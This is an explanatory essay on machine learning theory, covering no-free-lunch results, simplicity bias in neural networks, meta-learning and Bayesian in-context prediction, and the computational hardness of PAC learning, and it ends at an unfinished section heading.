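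No learner is best in this setting, but some are better than others. Given any learner, we can build a sequence that makes all its guesses wrong. A new learner can predict that sequence for as long as the data match it, then copy the old learner if they stop matching. It succeeds wherever the old one did, and on one more sequence. Some sequence defeats the new learner too, so we can repeat the process forever. Unlike the claim that no learner is best, Wolpert's claim that all learners are equal therefore depends on his average.

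It is hard to draw practical conclusions from Belot's comparisons because they don't account for how likely each sequence is. A meagre set can still contain almost everything that a learner will meet. Also, the proofs construct the sequences that defeat a particular learner by running a copy of it and contradicting its predictions. An opponent in a game might produce such sequences, but there is no obvious reason why the weather or human language would.

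### Justifying a learner relative to a model

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that no learner can succeed everywhere but deny that this leaves all learners equally unjustified. In their view, many standard methods take both data and a model, which is the set of rules the user wants to consider. The no-free-lunch theorems treat a method and its model as a single fixed learner. If we separate them, we can ask whether the method makes good use of whatever model it is given.

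One standard method picks the rule in the model that makes the fewest errors on the training examples. Suppose the model contains |F| rules, and the n training examples and the future cases are all independent draws from the same source. Then the chosen rule's expected error rate exceeds that of the best rule in the model by at most

√(ln |F| / 2n)

With a million rules and 10,000 examples, picking the rule that makes the fewest errors on the examples gets, on average, within about 2.6 percentage points of the best rule's error rate. The opposite method, picking the rule with the most errors, ends up on average within 2.6 points of the worst rule. These guarantees hold whatever the source of the data, which is a clear reason to prefer the first method.

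This seems to contradict Wolpert's theorem, under which the two methods do equally well. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain that if all labellings are equally likely and there are enough examples, even the best and worst rules in the model are expected to have error rates close to 50 per cent, so both methods do equally well. The guarantees also count errors on inputs from the training data, but this can make too little difference to explain the conflict. If the inputs have 40 yes-or-no features, all combinations are equally likely and there are fewer than a million examples, leaving out the seen inputs changes the expected error rate by less than about one in a million.

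Wolpert also objects that such guarantees fix the true labelling and average over possible training sets, while in practice we know the training set and not the labelling. He argues that converting such a guarantee into a statement conditional on the known training set requires a prior over labellings. This is an old dispute between Bayesian and other statisticians, and it doesn't affect the case for a method that does well on average whatever the true labelling is.

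A guarantee relative to a model is useful only if the model contains a good rule. Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the reasons for choosing a model usually rest on earlier experience, which has to be justified in turn. They conclude that this is the general problem of induction, which David Hume raised in the 18th century, and that machine learning doesn't make it worse. They also note that their separation of method and model works poorly for neural networks. A large network can represent almost any rule, so much of its bias comes from the way training picks one of the many rules that fit the data.

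### What the theorems forbid

Together, these results rule out a computable learner that does at least as well as every other computable learner on every computable problem. They also show that no one can prove a learner will do well on cases it hasn't seen without assuming something about where the problems come from. This applies to people and evolution as much as to machines.

The theorems allow a single learner to do well on language, images, chess and physics if those subjects share some structure that it can exploit. They also allow us to replace a learner with a better one. An improvement has to worsen performance on other problems only if we weight all possible problems equally, and most of that loss could be on noise that nobody wants to predict. A new learner could also make the same guesses as the old one with a thousandth of the computing. The two would be equal under Wolpert's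 theorems, which don't measure computing time.

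## Why do neural networks learn so many different real tasks?

Many real tasks follow rules that are simple compared with the amount of data, and neural networks tend to fit data with simple rules. This is the most common explanation of why similar networks can learn language, images and speech. It is incomplete, because some rules that can be written in one line are very hard for a network to find.

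A neural network computes its output with layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and applies a fixed activation function, commonly ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The arrangement of the units is called the network's architecture. Training usually starts from random weights and uses gradient descent, which repeatedly changes each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error on the training examples. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates that direction from a few examples at a time.

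This procedure does not explicitly require a simple rule, and a large network could fit the data with a rule that fails on every new example.

### Simplicity in data and in networks

Goldblum and colleagues measured how much structure real data contain. An ordinary compression program reduced a collection of Amazon reviews to 393 megabytes. Shuffling the data at random raised the compressed size to 837 megabytes, so much of the saving came from the order of the data. Recorded speech compressed to 8.4 gigabytes in its original order and 9.7 gigabytes after shuffling.

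Goldblum and colleagues also tested whether a network designed for one kind of data could learn from another. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, which works well because nearby pixels are related. They trained one on data from tables, such as records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, by turning the columns into pixels. Neighbouring pixels then had no special connection, but the network still predicted well.

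To explain this, they used a bound similar to the earlier one for choosing among a finite number of rules. With probability at least 1 − δ, the network's error rate on new cases exceeds its error rate on the n training examples by at most

√((K ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

where K is the length in bits of a compressed description of the trained network. Suppose that a network compresses to 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, and we want 99 per cent confidence. The gap is then at most 17 percentage points with 100,000 examples and about 5 with a million. The number of weights doesn't matter if the description is short. For the tables, this bound accounted for most of the network's performance.

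Goldblum and colleagues got such short descriptions by letting training adjust only 250 to 2,000 numbers, each of which changed many weights at once. The experiment therefore shows that simple, accurate solutions exist and that restricted training can find them. It is weaker evidence about which solutions ordinary training finds.

Their tests of language models didn't have this restriction. They gave GPT-3, a large language model from 2020, number sequences produced by short formulas, such as 0, 3, 8, 15 from (2 + i) × i. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially with the length of the shortest formula for it, much as it would under Solomonoff's prior. Larger versions of GPT-3 assigned simple sequences more probability than smaller ones did.

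GPT-3 could have picked up this preference from its training text, so Goldblum and colleagues also tested versions of an older model, GPT-2, with random weights. Each version produced 100,000 sequences of 100 binary symbols. They measured a sequence's complexity by the length of the shortest block that produces it when repeated. Coin tosses averaged 98.4 and the untrained networks 98.0, while trained versions averaged between 46 and 61. The gap between the first two is tiny, though far too consistent to be chance. The researchers argue that the simplicity bias of such networks leads to general-purpose learning, but in this test nearly all of the bias came from training on text.

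They also questioned the common advice to use small networks for small datasets and large ones for large datasets. They combined the outputs of a small and a large image network, with a penalty for relying on the large one. On CIFAR-10, a fairly small dataset of photographs, the combination was 93.9 per cent accurate, compared with 72.0 per cent for the large network alone. On the much bigger ImageNet dataset, it was 81.1 per cent accurate, compared with 69.8 per cent for the small network alone. On one other dataset, the combination scored about three points lower than the small network.

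### Most settings of the weights give simple functions

One explanation for the bias toward simple functions is based on how weights map to functions, rather than on the training method. Many settings of the weights make the network compute the same function. If simple functions take up most of the space of possible weights, a training method that searches this space is likely to end at one of them.

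Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested this on functions of seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs can be combined in 2⁷ = 128 ways, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, possible functions. They drew 100 million random settings of the network's weights and recorded which function each setting produced. They measured a function's complexity K by how far a standard method could compress the list of its 128 outputs. The probability of a function fell roughly as 2^(−K).

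This rate matters because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. The fall in each function's probability cancels this growth, so each level of complexity has about the same total probability. If the probability of a function fell only as 2^(−0.8K), the functions with complexity 100 would together be about a million (2²⁰) times as likely as those with complexity 0.

Earlier researchers had found similar biases but couldn't easily change them. Mingard and colleagues could, because in networks with a particular activation function, larger random starting weights weaken the bias. They trained strongly and weakly biased networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked one at random did no better than chance.

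When the target was simple, the strongly biased network made far fewer errors than the other network, although the other still produced the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as often as the average function. When the target was very complex, both did badly. The same change to the starting weights also increased errors on handwritten digits and on photographs. Since the network size and training method stayed the same, these results are good evidence that the bias causes the success on simple targets.

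Mingard and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule to the probability of each function under random weights, and could roughly predict which functions SGD would find. To a first approximation, SGD behaved like a random draw from all the weights that fit the data.

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, prove that such a draw can work. Suppose that a small network with d layers of w units can compute the true rule closely enough, and we use a larger network with D layers of W units. We can place the small network inside the large one and make the connections from the spare units to the working units almost zero. The spare units can then do almost anything, so the one small network corresponds to a huge number of settings of the large one. If we pick at random from all the settings that fit n examples, the probability of a wrong prediction on a new case is at most about

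wdWD / n

apart from constants and logarithms. Take a small network with 3 layers of 10 units and a large one with 10 layers of 1,000 units. The large network has about nine million weights, but the top of the fraction is only 300,000. An error rate below 1 per cent would still require 30 million examples, even if we ignore the constants. The theorem helps to explain why oversized networks can generalise, but the guarantee is too weak to be useful at this scale. Nobody could run the method on a large network either, because almost no random setting fits the data.

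### What training adds

Random guessing can train a network when the training set is very small, and several researchers have compared it with gradient descent. Goldblum and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment by Chiang and colleagues in which networks generalised well without gradient-based training. They conclude that architecture matters much more than the training method.

Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, got different results. Extra width helped networks trained with SGD do better on new data, but didn't help networks with guessed weights. Extra layers made both kinds worse. According to *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025), they also found that networks with guessed weights generalised less well than those trained by gradient descent.

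These results are compatible with those of Mingard and colleagues, who distinguish why large networks generalise at all from how to make them generalise better. They think large networks generalise because most weight settings produce simple functions. They also expect SGD to add useful biases of its own, which may account for much of the recent progress in large models.

Large networks may also be easier to train. Gradient descent makes small changes, so it can get stuck where no small change helps, even if a much better setting exists. More weights give it more directions to move in and more settings that produce a good function. But this explains only how a network fits its training data. Peleg and Hein compared networks that all fit their training data perfectly, so stochastic gradient descent must also have led the wide ones to better solutions among those that fit.

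### Functions built from small steps

Layers could help because many real functions consist of small steps. To recognise a face, for example, a network can find edges, combine them into eyes and mouths, and combine those into a face. Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call a function compositionally sparse if it combines a manageable number of steps that each depend on only a few variables. This structure may arise because physical processes build large patterns from local interactions, a possibility mentioned in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* (2026).

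When a function can be computed in steps, a deep network whose layers match those steps can be much smaller than a shallow one. To approximate such a function of d variables to within ε, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d) weights, while a suitable deep network needs about d × ε^(−2). With ten variables and ε = 0.1, that is ten billion weights compared with 1,000, ignoring constants.

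Danhofer and colleagues also prove that every function computable in polynomial time is compositionally sparse. This makes their explanation very general, but compositional sparsity therefore can't be enough to make a function learnable. Encryption also runs in polynomial time, and its output is meant to look random to anyone without the key. Danhofer and colleagues accept that a small network for a function may exist without any efficient way to learn it from examples. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) makes the same distinction and reports that compositional solutions appeared only within a narrow range of widths and depths.

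Seeing the intermediate steps of a computation can make it much easier to learn. Danhofer and colleagues argue that a system can learn any efficiently computable function if it has training data for each small step. Worked solutions in text provide some of this information, and the step-by-step reasoning that language models write before they answer may also provide some.

### Short programs that are hard to find

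Sparse parity is a simple rule that gradient descent struggles to learn. Suppose each input consists of 1,000 random bits, of which only ten matter. The label is 1 if an odd number of those ten bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. A short program can compute the label, and specifying the ten positions takes only about 78 bits.

A learner that has found nine of the ten positions can't predict better than a coin toss, because the missing bit reverses the answer half the time. Gradient descent follows small improvements, and here there are almost none until it has found all ten positions, which can be chosen in about 3 × 10²³ ways.

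If all the labels are correct, a different method solves the problem easily. We can treat each example as an equation and solve for the positions, which takes little more than 1,000 examples. So the difficulty comes from gradient descent, although mislabelled examples would defeat the equation method too.

A small change to the target can make it learnable. If we write the bits as +1 and −1, parity becomes a product. Consider the function

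x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃

In the function x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the first bit alone predicts part of the answer, so a network can learn that part first, then the product of two bits, then the product of three. Theorists call this a staircase function. Danhofer and colleagues cite a proof that SGD can learn such functions in polynomial time if it trains specialised networks one layer at a time. If the function were only x₁x₂x₃, no single bit or pair of bits would help predict the answer.

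Copying is another simple task that neural networks can fail to learn. In *Can Transformers Really Do It All?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to repeat sequences of 2 to 10 symbols. A standard transformer failed completely on longer sequences. A program that copies sequences of any length is very short, but the network had learned something else that also fit the training data.

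Teney and colleagues then used an automated method to design new versions of the transformer's fixed functions for particular tasks. A version for copying did better on longer sequences, though it didn't fully solve the problem. Versions for addition and nested arithmetic learned two to three times faster than the standard transformer. But many versions for one such task did worse than the standard transformer on others. For English text and code, the improvements were small and the new versions worked about equally well across datasets.

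The standard transformer therefore seems well suited to language and less suited to exact procedures. The networks studied were tiny compared with current models, and Teney and colleagues say the differences may vanish with more data. A language model can also write a copying program and run it, even if its network copies unreliably.

Parity and copying show that a bias towards what gradient descent finds easily differs from a bias towards short programs. *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) describes conflicting ways in which researchers use "simple", such as for functions whose output varies slowly with the input and for functions made of few straight pieces. Mingard and colleagues measure complexity by looking for repeated patterns, so their measure would rate a long run of the binary digits of pi as complex, although a short program prints them. Gradient descent can also make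 a large network memorise random labels that have no short program. A network can therefore have a strong simplicity bias and still approximate Solomonoff's predictor poorly on some very simple problems.

### Shortcuts

Even when a network finds a simple rule, it may be the wrong one. In *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on collages of a handwritten digit and a photograph, either of which was enough to predict the label during training. A standard ReLU network learned to use only the digit. On test collages where only the photograph was informative, its accuracy was about 10 per cent, which is chance for ten classes.

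This is called shortcut learning. The network could do well on any number of new collages like those in training. A guarantee that assumes the same source of data would hold, but the network fails when the source changes.

*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino et al., 2026) explains when more data should help. It treats learning as finding the shortest total description of the data, which includes both a rule and whatever the rule leaves unexplained. Suppose a shortcut takes 100 bits to describe and leaves 0.5 bits per label unexplained, while a better rule takes 1,100 bits and leaves 0.1. The shortcut gives the shorter total up to 2,500 examples, and the better rule does beyond that. In the paper's experiments, neural networks switched between rules in the same order as an ideal compressor.

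More data wouldn't help with the collages, because the digit already predicts every training label perfectly. Teney and colleagues made the network pay more attention to the photograph by changing its activation function. They chose the function using extra collages in which only the photograph predicted the label, so they still had to supply the information about which part mattered. After enough training, the network went back to relying mostly on simple features.

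They used the same method to search for better activation functions for other tasks. For image classification, the search found functions very similar to those already in use, and the gains were small. On 16 datasets of tables, standard networks often did worse than decision trees, an older method that makes predictions by applying a series of tests to the values in the columns. New activation functions closed the gap by letting the output change more sharply. This is compatible with Goldblum and colleagues' success on tables, because a network can predict well without being the best available method.

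Neural networks probably suit real tasks partly because people selected designs that did. Researchers spent years trying designs on images and keeping those that worked, so it isn't surprising that the designs they kept suit images.

Some of this search can be automated. Teney and colleagues optimised a single activation function for 22 arithmetic tasks at once. Networks using it averaged 61.5 per cent accuracy across the tasks, compared with 19.9 per cent for networks using ReLU. Networks using a function optimised for just one of the tasks averaged 54.0 per cent across all 22.

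## Can a system learn how to learn, and what bounds it?

Meta-learning uses experience of many tasks to improve how a system learns new ones. It works only if the new tasks resemble the old ones in some way that the system can detect. In an example from *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang et al., 2019), an agent trained to find rewards in a single maze learns the way through that maze, while an agent trained in many different mazes learns how to explore a new one.

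### Baxter's model

In ordinary learning, the learner picks a rule from a fixed set, called a hypothesis space. A larger space is more likely to contain a good rule, but the learner needs more examples to find it. *A Model of Inductive Bias Learning* (Baxter, 2000) describes a learner that also chooses the space.

In this model, a task P is a probability distribution over inputs and their correct labels. The tasks themselves come from a task distribution Q. The learner receives n tasks from Q with m examples of each, and it has a family of hypothesis spaces to choose from. It wants the space H with the smallest value of

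er(H) = the average, over tasks P from Q, of the lowest error that any rule in H has on P

The learner doesn't know Q, so it uses the average of the lowest training errors on its n tasks. Baxter proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is too low by at most ε for every space in the family, provided that

n ≥ (256/ε²) ln(8C₁/δ) and m ≥ (256/(nε²)) ln(8C₂/δ)

and that n and m are both at least 64/ε². Roughly speaking, C₁ is the number of significantly different spaces in the family. C₂ is the number of significantly different ways to choose one space and then n rules from it, one for each task. The constants are very large. With ε and δ both at 0.05, the first condition requires more than 500,000 tasks even if C₁ is 1, so the form of the bound is more useful than the numbers.

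Suppose a hospital gives every patient the same 100 yes-or-no tests. All diseases of a certain kind depend on the same three tests, but nobody knows which three. There are 161,700 ways to choose them. A rule for diagnosing one disease assigns yes or no to each of the 2³ = 8 possible results of those three tests, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. For n diseases, there are 161,700 × 256ⁿ possible combinations of three tests and n rules.

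If the data contain no errors, we can use a simpler bound than Baxter's. To be 95 per cent sure that any set of rules that fits the data is wrong at most 5 per cent of the time, averaged over the diseases, it is enough to have

m = (ln 161,700 + n ln 256 + ln 20) / 0.05n

patients for each disease.

| Diseases | Patients for each disease |
|---|---|
| 1 | 411 |
| 10 | 141 |
| 100 | 114 |

The choice of tests adds about 12 to the top of the fraction however many diseases there are, so the amount it adds per disease shrinks as we include more diseases. The choice of rule adds about 5.5 per disease, no matter how many we include.

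When a new disease turns up, 171 patients are enough for a learner that already knows the right three tests, compared with 411 for one that starts from nothing. (The figure is above 114 because the guarantee now has to hold for a single disease instead of an average over 100.)

The learner also needs to see enough diseases, because three tests might explain the first two diseases by coincidence. If the same tests explain 300 diseases chosen at random, and we know the exact rule for each disease, we can be 95 per cent confident that the tests work for at least 95 per cent of diseases from the same source.

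Baxter applied the model to neural networks in which all tasks share the early layers. If those layers have W weights and compute k features, the number of examples needed for each of n tasks grows in proportion to k + W/n, and the number of tasks needed grows in proportion to W. He proved that the estimate for examples is close to the best possible for networks with yes-or-no units. The estimate for tasks may be far too high. In one experiment, features trained on 400 Japanese characters were good enough to classify about 2,600 others, although the network had several hundred thousand weights.

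The guarantee covers only the average error across tasks. If that average is 2 per cent, as many as a fifth of the tasks could still have an error of 10 per cent or more.

Baxter's bounds also leave out computing time, which experience can reduce too. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* explains how this could work for a method like Levin search, which tries short programs first. If some pieces of code keep appearing in successful programs, we can give them short names, and any program that uses the names becomes shorter and easier to find. Suppose a program that solves a problem in one second consists of five 20-bit pieces. At 100 bits, the bound on the search time is 4 × 10^22 years. If all five pieces are among 16 common ones, each can have a four-bit name. The program then takes 21 bits, including one to show that it uses the names, and the bound falls to 24 days. Programs that don't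 use the names need the extra bit too, so finding one can take twice as long.

### No free lunch for meta-learners

All of these gains depend on new tasks having something in common with old ones, and the no-free-lunch argument applies to that assumption too. Suppose we know which of the eight kinds of oatmeal in the earlier example Ann likes, and we want to predict which ones Bob likes. Each of them could have any of 2⁸ = 256 sets of tastes, so there are 65,536 possible combinations for the pair. If all of these are equally likely, knowing Ann's tastes doesn't help us predict Bob's, and neither would knowing the tastes of a thousand other people. Averaged uniformly over all possible sequences of tasks, every meta-learner is right about the untried parts of a new task half the time, however many tasks it has already seen.

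Baxter's assumption that all tasks come from one distribution rules out this uniform average, but it doesn't help much by itself. Suppose we treat every possible distribution over the 256 sets of tastes as equally likely. Learning Ann's tastes then raises the probability that Bob's are identical from 1 in 256 to 2 in 257. If Ann likes a certain kind of oatmeal, the probability that Bob likes it rises from 50 per cent to 50.2 per cent.

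A meta-learner therefore needs its own bias about how tasks are related. In Baxter's model, this is the family of hypothesis spaces, which he calls the learner's "hyper-bias". If the family contained only the space of all possible rules, past tasks would not help with new ones. Somebody has to choose the family, and a system that learned to choose it would need another bias.

Baxter argues that the bias at each level is often much easier to get right than the one below, which makes this regress less of a problem. In the hospital example, somebody would have to name the right three tests to give an ordinary learner a good bias, whereas a meta-learner needs only the assumption that some three tests work for all the diseases. If that assumption were wrong and every disease depended on a different three, pooling the data wouldn't help.

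The regress can also stop with Solomonoff's predictor, which has no higher level to learn because all of its bias comes from the choice of universal machine. It can treat all the tasks as one long sequence, so it doesn't need a separate method for learning across tasks. Suppose 1,000 bits of program capture what the tasks have in common, and each task takes another 50 bits. The predictor then makes at most about 1,000 + 50n mistakes on n tasks, which is an average of 60 per task for 100 tasks. If it started again each time, the limit would be about 1,050 per task.

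Nothing justifies that last choice without assuming something about the world, which is Hume's problem again. But a bias can work without justification if it suits the tasks. People and other animals got their first biases from evolution, which favoured learners that did well in the conditions of the time. Their biases also helped their descendants, because conditions usually changed slowly. Engineers give a neural network its first biases when they choose its architecture and training method, and training data can then add biases that nobody designed.

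### How a network learns to act like a Bayesian

Ortega and colleagues explain how data can do this. They consider networks with memory, whose predictions can depend on everything so far in the current sequence. In each round of training, a computer picks a task at random and uses it to produce a sequence. The network predicts each item from the ones before it, without receiving a label for the task. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the log loss, and the computer clears the network's memory before the next task.

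Suppose half the tasks use a coin that lands heads three times in four, and the other half use one that lands heads one time in four. Out of 3,200 training sequences, about 1,600 will start with heads, 1,200 from the first coin and 400 from the second. The next toss will also be heads in about 1,000 of these, 900 from the first coin and 100 from the second. To minimise its log loss, the network has to predict heads after a first toss of heads with probability 1,000/1,600, or 62.5 per cent.

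Bayes' rule gives the same answer. After one head, the probability that the first coin is the one being tossed is 3/4, so the probability of another head is 3/4 × 3/4 + 1/4 × 1/4 = 62.5 per cent. After two heads, both methods give 70 per cent. The training data contain the frequencies that Bayes' rule would calculate, so the network only has to fit them.

After training, the weights stay fixed and only the memory changes. The network can still learn about a new coin by reading its tosses. Language models do something similar when they pick up a task from a few examples in a prompt, which is called in-context learning.

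Ortega and colleagues trained a small network on ten-toss sequences from coins with many different biases. Its memory states formed a grid that closely resembled a table of how many heads and tails had come up, and those two counts are all an ideal predictor needs to remember.

The prior in this method is the task distribution used for training. *A Bayesian/Information Theoretic Model of Bias Learning*, Baxter's Bayesian version of his model, also treats the prior as an objective fact about where tasks come from rather than a degree of belief. If a task has probability w in training, an ideal network needs at most log₂(1/w) more bits to encode a sequence from that task than a predictor that knew the task from the start. For a task with probability 1/1000, that is about 10 bits in total, however long the sequence is. As before, this assumes that the network can represent the ideal predictor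 and that training finds it.

### Training on random programs

If the prior comes from the training tasks, a network trained on the output of random programs should learn something like Solomonoff's prior. Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues tried this in *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024). They generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for at most 1,000 steps and kept up to 256 symbols of output. They then trained several kinds of network, in three sizes, on about 64 million sequences per network.

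They proved that this method approaches a version of Solomonoff's predictor as the limits on program length, running time and output grow, given unlimited data and a network that can learn from it. Under mild conditions, a generator can favour interesting programs instead of sampling uniformly and remain universal, as long as every program keeps some positive probability. In the programming language they used, this produced 137 times as many interesting programs.

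Nobody can compute the ideal predictions for the output of random programs, so Grau-Moya and colleagues also trained networks on sequences from random context trees, for which context-tree weighting gives the exact Bayesian answer. The largest transformer matched it. On the program output, larger networks generally did better, and all the networks beat a loose benchmark calculated from the underlying programs, which the networks never saw.

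The evidence that the networks learned something more general is weaker. Transformers trained on random programs became slightly more accurate on a set of 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. In principle a random program could play chess or print the works of Shakespeare, but random sampling almost never produces such a program. Grau-Moya and colleagues point out that language models have an advantage because people wrote their training text, which is much closer to the tasks people want done.

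The transformers also failed on sequences of 1,024 symbols, four times as long as those in training. They failed even on the context trees, where the largest transformer had been optimal at the training length. LSTMs, an older type of network with memory, did better.

### Outside the training distribution

In *Algorithmic Compression via Pretrained Neural Networks*, Genewein, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2026) suggest that the transformers failed because they had not been trained on such high position numbers. The exact Bayesian method works at any length, so the problem came from the architecture. They emphasise that the theory guarantees nothing about data outside the training distribution, where a network's predictions can differ from the Bayesian ones by any amount.

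Perfect training wouldn't remove every limit. In one experiment, networks learned to predict flips of coins whose bias changed at unpredictable moments. They closely matched the ideal predictor for the pattern of changes in their training data, but did worse than the ideal on another pattern. The exact Bayesian method for the first pattern has the same weakness.

Prompts are limited in a similar way. If a task has positive probability in training, some prompt can make an ideal Bayesian predictor assign it a probability close to 1, but no prompt can do this for a task with zero probability. Prompts also cannot produce some mixtures of tasks. Suppose a network has trained on coins with every possible bias. A prompt with 70 heads and 30 tails will make it predict heads with a probability of about 70 per cent. But no series of tosses will make it treat the next coin as equally likely to have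 a bias of 30 or 70 per cent, because more tosses concentrate its probability around a single bias.

Real language models aren't ideal Bayesians even on simple data. If an ideal Bayesian predictor generated further coin tosses from its own predictions, its probability of heads could rise or fall, but it would stay the same on average. Genewein and colleagues cite tests by Falck and others in which leading language models systematically violated this condition, but reply that the theory predicts Bayesian behaviour only for a perfectly trained network.

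Large models can nevertheless do well on data that look very different from their training text. Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights trained only on text, compressed images to 48 per cent of their original size and speech to 21 per cent. PNG, a format designed for images, compressed the images to 62 per cent, and FLAC, designed for audio, compressed the speech to 30 per cent. These figures leave out the size of the model itself, which would more than cancel the savings on the amounts of data tested.

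*Compression via Pre-trained Transformers* (Heurtel-Depeiges, Ruoss and colleagues, 2025) used much smaller models, with up to 20 million weights, trained on 165 gigabytes of text, images or sound. The models could handle several kinds of data if they were trained on them, but transfer to other kinds was generally weak. The difference may come from the size of the models or the variety of their training data. It is also hard to tell what lies outside a large language model's training distribution, because nobody has a good definition of a "task" for text from the whole internet.

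A predictor can do badly on rare tasks even when they are in the training distribution. *Approximate Solomonoff Induction* (Li and Teng, 2026) studied predictors that are only approximately Bayesian. Suppose one training sequence in a million starts in a particular way, and after that start a network predicts the next 100,000 bits no better than a coin toss. This adds at most 100,000 bits to the loss on that sequence but only 0.1 bits to the average loss per sequence, so a developer who looks only at the average would hardly notice.

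Li and Teng also bound the damage when the tasks in use differ from those in training. Let η be the network's average extra log loss per sequence, compared with the ideal Bayesian predictor. If no task is more than C times as common in use as it was in training, the average extra prediction error, added up over a whole sequence, is at most proportional to

log C + Cη

Adding more examples of a rare but important task makes C smaller. If the rare sequences made up one in a hundred instead of one in a million, an average loss of 0.1 bits would allow only about 10 bits of random guessing. Other tasks would get slightly less weight. Li and Teng see this as a reason to add targeted or artificial training data, but someone must first know which tasks are missing.

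### Widening the range

The same limits apply when an AI system tries to improve how its successor learns. If it tests many training methods on enough tasks and keeps the best one, that method should also work on new tasks from the same source. To find a method that works on a wider range of tasks, the system needs tasks from that range and feedback that shows which answers are right.

Training on a broad enough range of tasks can teach a system to adapt quickly to new ones. Genewein and colleagues' review describes AdA, an agent that trained on a vast set of automatically generated tasks in a simulated 3D world and learned to adapt to new tasks within a handful of attempts, about as fast as people do. But nobody can calculate in advance which tasks will produce a particular ability. Ortega and colleagues knew of no adequate formal language for even describing the relevant structure of a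 set of tasks.

AI systems can create some of the new tasks themselves. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein and colleagues consider it plausible that AI models already help to create or select better training data for later ones. They also suggest that systems could get past a shortage of human data by training on their own interactions with simulations and the real world. This is easiest when a computer can check the results, as it can for many programs and mathematical proofs.

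Without any such check, generated data are much less useful. In the hospital example, a system could invent a million patients and diagnose them with its current rule. A successor trained on these cases might learn to apply the rule faster, but it couldn't discover from them that the rule was wrong. Even a system that started with the right three tests would need real patients to find out what each of the eight possible results means for a new disease.

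## How hard is learning for ordinary computers?

A computer may have no quick way to find the rule that produced a set of examples, even when there are enough examples to determine the rule. The patient numbers in the hospital example apply only if the learner can always find a rule that fits the data. With more tests and more complicated rules, that search could take longer than the age of the universe.

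### PAC learning

In 1984 Leslie Valiant proposed a model of learning, now called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, that counts computing time as well as examples. The learner receives inputs drawn at random from an unknown distribution and labeled by an unknown rule from a known class. With probability at least 1 − δ, it must produce a rule whose error rate on new inputs from the same distribution is at most ε. It must do this for every distribution and every rule in the class, in time polynomial in the size of the inputs, 1/ε and 1/δ.

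If time didn't matter, the learner could go through all the rules in the class and pick any that fits. For a class of |H| rules, this works with

m = (ln |H| + ln(1/δ)) / ε

examples, which is the formula behind the hospital table. For infinite classes, a quantity called the VC dimension plays the role of ln |H|. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules in the class can label in every possible way. Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, point out that the researchers who proved this in the 1980s already suspected that learners might have to trade examples against computing time.

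### One rule, two forms

Suppose a patient needs treatment if any one of three combinations of symptoms is present:

(a and b) or (c and d) or (e and not f)

This is a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula. With 100 possible symptoms, each combination can include a symptom, its absence or neither, so there are at most 3^300, or about 10^143, such formulas. The number of patients needed grows only with the natural logarithm of that number, which is about 330, so about 6,700 patients are enough to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below 5 per cent. But no computer can go through 10^143 formulas.

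Leonard Pitt and Valiant proved in 1988 that there is no fast alternative, unless randomised algorithms can solve every NP problem in polynomial time. Their proof turns a colouring problem into a learning problem. We have some points, with links between some of them, and want to colour each point red, green or blue so that no two linked points match. This is NP-hard. Give each point a variable and create these examples:

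- For each point, a positive example in which that point's variable is false and all the others are true.
- For each link, a negative example in which the variables at its two ends are false and all the others are true.

If a valid colouring exists, a 3-term formula fits all the examples. Its red term requires the variables of all non-red points to be true, and the green and blue terms work the same way. A red point's example satisfies the red term, because the term leaves out the only false variable. A link's example satisfies no term, because its ends have different colours and so every term includes at least one of their false variables.

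Conversely, any 3-term formula that fits the examples gives a valid colouring if we colour each point by a term that its example satisfies. If two linked points shared a term, that term couldn't depend on either of their variables, so the link's negative example would satisfy it too and the formula wouldn't fit. A PAC learner with a small enough ε has to fit every example, so it would find a colouring whenever one exists.

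Yet the same rules are easy to learn if the learner can write its answer differently. Multiplying out the treatment formula gives eight clauses, which must all be true:

(a or c or e) and (a or c or not f) and (a or d or e) and … and (b or d or not f)

Any 3-term formula can be rewritten as a list of such clauses. To learn the list, a computer starts with every possible clause of up to three present or absent symptoms, which is about 1.3 million clauses for 100 symptoms. It then crosses out each clause that is false for some patient who needed treatment. This never removes a clause in the true rule, so every patient in the data who satisfies all the remaining clauses needed treatment.

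There are about 2^1,300,000 possible lists, so the formula above now gives an upper limit of about 18 million patients, instead of 6,700. The learner may need far fewer in practice. Checking every clause against all 18 million patients takes at most 24 trillion steps, or about seven hours at a billion steps a second.

A proper learner must answer with a rule from the class it is learning, while an improper learner can use any rule that a computer can apply quickly. Blanc and colleagues mention another case where this difference matters. Pitt and Valiant showed that it is hard to learn rules that count how many of certain symptoms are present if the learner must give every symptom a weight of 0 or 1. If the weights can be any numbers, standard methods find a good rule quickly.

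An NP-hardness proof for a proper learner is therefore weak evidence that the task itself is hard. The difficulty may come only from the required form of the answer. Allowing a larger set of possible answers can make the search easier, which fits the observation that oversized neural networks are often easier to train.

### Training three nodes

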